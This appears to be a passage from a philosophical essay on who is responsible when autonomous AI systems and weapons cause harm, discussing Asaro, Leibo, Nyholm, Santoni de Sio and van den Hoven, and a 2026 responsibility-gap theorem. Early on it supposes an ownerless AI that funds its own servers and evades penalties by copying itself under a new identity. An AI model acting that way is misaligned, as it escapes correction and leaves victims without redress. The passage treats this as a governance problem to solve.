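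In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Joel Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society confers because doing so is useful. On this view, a society can make a machine a person for some purpose without first finding out whether it is conscious or rational. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 without claiming that it was conscious. A society can also confer only some of the rights and duties, so it could penalize an AI system without letting it vote.

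Leibo and colleagues' main case is an AI system that outlives its owner. It keeps running because it earns enough to pay for its own servers, and eventually it causes some harm. They propose to treat it as maritime law treats ships. Shipowners may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so a court can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the claim. Similarly, a court could seize the AI system's money or shut down its software. Requiring a human sponsor for every system would be simpler, but they think this would fail too often, because sponsors can die or disappear, and those who appear in court may say they could not foresee what the system did.

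A ship is worth arresting because it is valuable and hard to copy. An AI system might have no money, or might evade a penalty by copying itself and carrying on under a new identity. To address this, Leibo and colleagues suggest registration, deposits that a system would forfeit for misconduct, and permanent records of which system created which. Companies that provide the underlying models could refuse to serve unregistered systems. People would therefore still have to do much of the enforcement, even where the machine is the defendant.

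These measures might compensate victims, but they would not show that the machine is to blame, any more than arresting a ship shows that the ship is to blame. Leibo and colleagues reject this distinction because they think communities confer moral status as well as legal status. Their view is hard to accept because medieval courts sometimes tried pigs for killing children, and the pigs were not to blame even though the courts treated them as if they were.

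A system without an owner is still a difficulty for Asaro. If the owner is alive but hidden, it is fair to hold him responsible, and the problem is finding him. If he is dead, he may deserve blame for releasing something that nobody could stop, but he cannot explain himself or compensate anyone. If he took every reasonable precaution and the system changed long after his death, there may be nobody to blame. Asaro's claim is strongest when someone alive still has power over the machine.

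## If responsibility stays with people, who bears it?

Several people can have power over the same machine, so it is not obvious which of them should answer for it. A self-driving taxi, for example, has an owner, a manufacturer, programmers and perhaps a supervisor at a screen. In his 2016 paper, Asaro calls the legal side of this difficulty the liability problem, or how to keep holding people liable for machines that increasingly act on their own. He also describes a responsibility problem, which is how to ensure that people take moral responsibility for the machines they make and use.

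### The liability problem

Suppose a delivery robot keeps learning after its sale. It learns that crossing a petrol station saves time, and it knocks down a customer there. To win damages from the manufacturer, the customer would normally have to show that the accident was foreseeable. According to Asaro, courts ask whether the manufacturer knew of the problem, whether a reasonable person should have foreseen it, or whether standard industry practice would have revealed it. The answer to all three may be no, because the robot had not yet learned the shortcut when it left the factory.

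Nobody misused the robot, so there is no careless user to sue, and the customer cannot sue the robot. Asaro thinks ordinary liability fails when a machine both behaves unpredictably and causes harm without being a legal agent. Criminal law is not much help either, since a prosecutor must show that someone intended a crime or ran a foreseeable risk serious enough to be criminally negligent.

Any solution has to compensate victims adequately, so someone with money must pay. Asaro adds that it must also be fair to whoever pays. They should be able to understand the risk they are taking on and have some control over the machine to manage that risk. He considers several remedies and finds a drawback in each.

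Joint and several liability lets a victim collect the full damages from any one of the parties at fault. If a court finds the robot's owner 90 per cent at fault for modifying it and the manufacturer 10 per cent, and the owner is bankrupt, the manufacturer pays the customer in full. But manufacturers would respond by preventing people from modifying their products, which would hold back the hobbyists and open-source developers who produce many new ideas. Those developers also have little money, so people harmed by what they build might get nothing.

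Strict liability makes a designated party, usually the manufacturer or owner, pay for any harm regardless of fault. The law holds the keeper of a tiger strictly liable but applies a milder rule to the owner of a domestic animal. Some roboticists have suggested classifying robots as wild or domesticated in the same way. Asaro asks how anyone would establish that a learning machine is domesticated and will stay that way. He also expects strict liability to slow the adoption of useful machines, because companies would face a large and uncertain risk. Makers of self-driving cars or trading software might earn enough to accept that risk, but makers of many other useful products would not.

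Insurance spreads the cost of accidents, provided that actuaries can estimate roughly how many there will be and how bad they will be. Because actuaries don't have to predict each accident, insurance avoids much of Matthias's problem. It works less well for a machine that keeps changing, since its record may be of little use in predicting next year's accidents. Asaro thinks that insurers may need ways to make the machines more predictable and that some catastrophes may be too large to insure.

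The remaining options are prohibition, which would also block many beneficial machines, and permission, under which society accepts the harms. Asaro expects permission to leave many victims without compensation and eventually to turn the public against the technology. He prefers to rethink agency and liability from the beginning, but admits it is not yet clear how this would work.

Asaro may be too hard on strict liability. A company that cannot afford to pay for the injuries its robots cause leaves the victims to pay for them, which is his own objection to permission. Insurance could also turn the company's uncertain risk into a known premium, at least for machines with a track record.

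This paper is in tension with the claim that responsibility stays with people. If permission would produce "many harms for which no one might be liable", liability does not stay with people automatically. Asaro could answer that moral responsibility stays even where liability lapses, and that a person can be responsible while refusing to admit it. But this answer covers only some cases. By his own standard of fairness, a person should not have to pay for harm done by a machine whose risks she could neither understand nor manage, and it is hard to see why she would deserve blame for it either. The claim is easier to defend as a demand that lawmakers and engineers make sure someone always has enough understanding and control of the machine to answer for it. However, this version concedes to Matthias that a gap can open where they fail.

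### Why weapons are different

Davey interviewed Asaro for the Future of Life Institute and reports in *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?* (2016) that he sees a fundamental difference between a weapon and a self-driving car. The car's designers are trying to avoid harm, and the threat of lawsuits gives them a further reason to make it safe. Anyone who uses a weapon intends harm, and so has a special duty to ensure that its use is legitimate.

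The remedies for the delivery robot are also largely unavailable in war. An army could sue the supplier of a defective weapon, but someone whom the weapon wrongly targeted has "no real legal recourse". Asaro's worry that commanders will feel less responsible for unpredictable systems is therefore more serious than a similar worry about car manufacturers, who can expect to pay damages however responsible they feel. Asaro's remedy is that people must be able to exercise their moral agency. Davey takes this to mean that commanders must show they can fully control a system before they use it in war. Asaro goes further and would prohibit automating decisions to use lethal force.

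In his 2012 paper on banning autonomous weapons, Asaro explains which decisions he means. The US Air Force divides an attack into six steps, which are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A system is an autonomous weapon in his sense if it carries out the target or engage step without direct human control, even if people do the rest. His argument for a ban is roughly this:

1. Killing in war is lawful only if it respects the rules on distinguishing combatants from civilians, on proportionality and on military necessity.
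2. Applying these rules requires judgement about the particular situation.
3. The law gives people the duty to make that judgement, and they cannot fulfil it by handing the judgement to a machine.
4. So nobody may allow a machine to start using lethal force without a human decision about that use of force.

The second step is plausible. A civilian who fires a rifle may be fighting for one side or defending his family against an unlawful attack, and he loses his legal protection only in the first case. But the difficulty of telling these cases apart does not by itself justify a permanent ban, since machines might learn to do it. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block unlawful attacks, and argues that robots could obey the law better than soldiers because robots can be sacrificed.

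Asaro answers that whether a machine could make such decisions well is a separate question from whether it should make them. He compares war with a court, where due process includes the right to question how a rule applies and to appeal to human understanding. In his view, no level of accuracy would justify replacing the judge with a machine. His argument is stronger for courts than for battlefields, because a soldier under artillery fire already has no way to question or appeal the decision to fire. If Arkin's robots did kill fewer civilians, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths, and its defenders would have to explain why the duty to decide in person matters more than preventing them.

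In November 2026, governments at UN talks in Geneva agreed to start discussing options for regulating autonomous weapons. They have two years to suggest rules, which could be legally binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots: U.N. talks fall short of hopes for legally binding rules* (2026).

### Machines as supervised partners

The philosopher Sven Nyholm thinks people are responsible for what most machines do because the machines do not act alone. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2017), he accepts that a self-driving car is a fairly sophisticated agent. It pursues a goal, follows traffic rules and defers to a supervisor, although it cannot defend its choices or respond to criticism. But someone else chose its goal. Nyholm compares the car to a child who rakes leaves at a parent's request while the parent watches. The child does most of the work, but she and the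 parent are doing the job together. They would not be acting together if the child had decided on her own to play with toys.

The same can hold for a crime. If an adult and a child rob a bank on the adult's initiative, we should hold the adult responsible, even if the child carries the gun. Nyholm says a military robot likewise works with the officers who set its goals and will stop using it if it serves them badly. Its engineers may share the responsibility if they keep updating it to suit the officers. To decide who is most responsible, he suggests asking who supervises the robot, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to watch it, and who broadly understands how it works.

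These questions are useful because the answer to each may be a different person. After a Google car hit a bus in 2016, the company accepted some responsibility. When a driver died that year in a Tesla on autopilot, Tesla said the customer is always in control. Nyholm thinks each position makes some sense, depending on whether the company or the driver was supervising the car.

In Sparrow's case of the aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers, the commander is the first candidate for responsibility on Nyholm's view. The aircraft was serving his military goals, and its unpredictability does not excuse him, since someone who knowingly uses a dangerous randomised device is responsible for the harm it does. But the comparison with the bank robbery is imperfect, because the adult wanted a robbery, whereas the commander presumably did not want the aircraft to kill surrendering soldiers. He can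 also stop using the aircraft afterwards, but that does not help the men it has already killed. "Supervision" can mean watching the attack with the power to call it off, or only learning of it afterwards, which gives much less control. Nyholm grants that there could be real responsibility gaps if people completely lost control of a machine, and says it is imperative to build machines that people can control or at least stop.

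### Meaningful human control

Many governments and campaigners say that weapons must remain under meaningful human control, so that people control them well enough to answer for what the weapons do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, try to define how much control that is. They adapt John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's compatibilist theory, in which a person is responsible for an action if it came from a process in her that responds to reasons and that she has made her own. Someone acting under a powerful drug fails the first condition, and someone who has been brainwashed may fail the second.

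Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process by which people act, and turn the two conditions into requirements for its design:

- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons. If there were children at the target, it would detect them and behave as those reasons require. An image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background would fail a test of this kind, even while its answers were correct.
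- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand both what it can do and that others may justly blame her for its effects.

Tracing can reach back to an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car when it crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive. Similarly, a commander who launches a weapon can be responsible for what it does hours later. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore reject Asaro's requirement that a person decide on each attack shortly before it happens. They think a highly autonomous weapon could in principle remain under meaningful human control, though they agree with Asaro that the weapons of their time could not meet the tracking condition if left to start attacks unsupervised.

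Sparrow's aircraft fails the tracking condition if the commander wanted a lawful attack, because it acted on reasons of its own. Whether anyone is responsible then depends on details that Sparrow leaves out. If the commander launched the aircraft knowing that it might bomb prisoners, the killings trace back to his decision. If he secretly wanted the prisoners dead and chose the aircraft for that purpose, the aircraft may even have been under his control. A war crime can happen under meaningful human control, because such control makes someone answerable for the system but doesn't make the system good.

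The hardest version for Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory resembles one of their own examples. The programmers understand the weapon's limits but assume that commanders will allow for them. The commanders accept that they are responsible but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is arguably a responsibility gap, because no single person meets both parts of the tracing condition. This conclusion seems too quick, because not feeling responsible does not excuse programmers who know that a weapon cannot recognise surrender and say nothing. Whoever sent the commanders to war without training may also be to blame. The case for a gap would be more convincing if everyone had taken proper care.

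Asaro had already criticised an earlier proposal, by these philosophers and a colleague, to build accountability into complex systems. In his 2016 paper, he calls such approaches ad hoc because they try to preserve traditional concepts without explaining how to define or regulate autonomous agency. The criticism has less force against the later theory, which offers a general account of control. The later theory also gives engineers something to work on now, while Asaro's alternative is still a research plan.

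### The danger of a scapegoat

A rule that some person must always answer for a machine is easy to satisfy formally. An army could require an officer to sign for every launch and court-martial him when something went wrong, even if he had no real power over the weapon. This would close the gap but be unfair to the officer, which was Sparrow's objection to simply declaring commanders responsible. It also might not work, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that tribunals may find it hard to enforce criminal responsibility against someone who lacked the relevant control.

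Asaro's requirement of a human decision could itself produce such an officer, as he recognises in his 2012 paper. He describes a poorly trained person at a screen who sees a stream of targets and has to press a button to approve each attack. Without time to think or enough information, this person may be no better than an automaton. Asaro therefore says a human in the loop is necessary but not sufficient. The person also needs time to deliberate, suitable training and good information.

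*The Accountability Horizon*, which appeared in 2026, turns a version of this objection into a theorem. It concerns human-agent collectives, groups of people and machines that act together. For example, a diagnostic program might inform a treatment program, whose recommendations a physician reviews before sending updates back to the first program. The theorem sets four conditions for dividing responsibility among the members of such a group:

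1. Only members whose actions affect an outcome can have a share of the responsibility for it.
2. No member's share can exceed the probability with which that member could foresee the outcome.
3. At least one share must be larger than some minimum.
4. The shares must add up to one.

The theorem measures a machine's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1: how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. Let *a* be the lowest autonomy of any machine in a loop like the one in the hospital. *The Accountability Horizon* argues that nobody in the loop can foresee its joint outcome with a probability above 1 − *a*. With *n* members, their shares of responsibility can then add up to at most *n*(1 − *a*), which is less than one whenever *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, or two-thirds in a loop of three. If *a* is 0.7 in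 that loop, each member can have at most 0.3 of the responsibility, so the total is at most 0.9 and at least a tenth belongs to nobody.

More audits would not help unless they made the machines less autonomous. Above the limit on autonomy, one could still make the shares of responsibility add up by naming a scapegoat, an overseer who had no effect on the outcome, but this would violate the first two conditions.

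The result assumes that each machine's behaviour is at least roughly a mixture of what people want and a policy of its own. It also assumes that the members' effects on one another die down until the group settles into a stable pattern, and that a member can foresee an outcome if and only if it can affect it. The theorem does not rule out a fair division below the limit, or in groups without a loop between people and machines. In the worked examples, the hospital scores 0.175 and a trading firm 0.621, both under two-thirds. A government office where officials review every AI draft has no loop. Sparrow's aircraft is probably outside the theorem's scope too, since he describes no loop between the aircraft and the commander. Tests on 3,000 randomly generated groups agreed with the theorem, but they only check that the model is consistent with itself and don't test it against real organisations.

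The four conditions at first seem even worse for Asaro than the theorem suggests, because they allow machines to have shares of responsibility. If only people can be responsible, the single physician in the hospital loop can bear at most 0.825 of the responsibility, and nobody bears the rest, even though the hospital is far below the limit.

Asaro's best reply is to reject the second condition. Suppose a man drops a brick from a motorway bridge without looking, with a one in ten chance of hitting a car, and it hits one. The condition would give him at most a tenth of the responsibility, although nobody else did anything. That would leave a responsibility gap with no machine involved, which suggests that the condition is wrong. People can be fully responsible for taking a risk that probably would have turned out well. *The Accountability Horizon* defends the condition partly by citing the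 idea that damages should reflect the probability that the defendant caused the harm. But that idea applies when it is unclear who caused an injury, and the man clearly caused this one.

Asaro could also object that the proof assumes that people outside the loop have no effect on the outcome. This leaves out the executive who decided to connect the machines and the engineers who built them, whom Asaro would want to question. Another option, which *The Accountability Horizon* itself suggests, is to hold the group responsible together, with joint and several liability as a precedent. This would do more to help victims than to identify who is to blame.

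Asaro could instead accept the theorem and use it to support a ban. If a fair division of responsibility is impossible above some level of autonomy, and killing requires someone to be responsible, then nobody should build weapons above that level. His 2012 paper already makes the moral part of this argument: intentionally designing systems without responsible and accountable agents is itself unethical. So when the operator is not to blame, whoever designed the operator's job may be. This reply does not depend on predicting the weapon's behaviour, since a designer can know before the first launch that the operator will have three seconds to consider each target. But the designer is then to blame for creating a bad system, not for a particular killing, and Sparrow thinks the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who is responsible for the killing.
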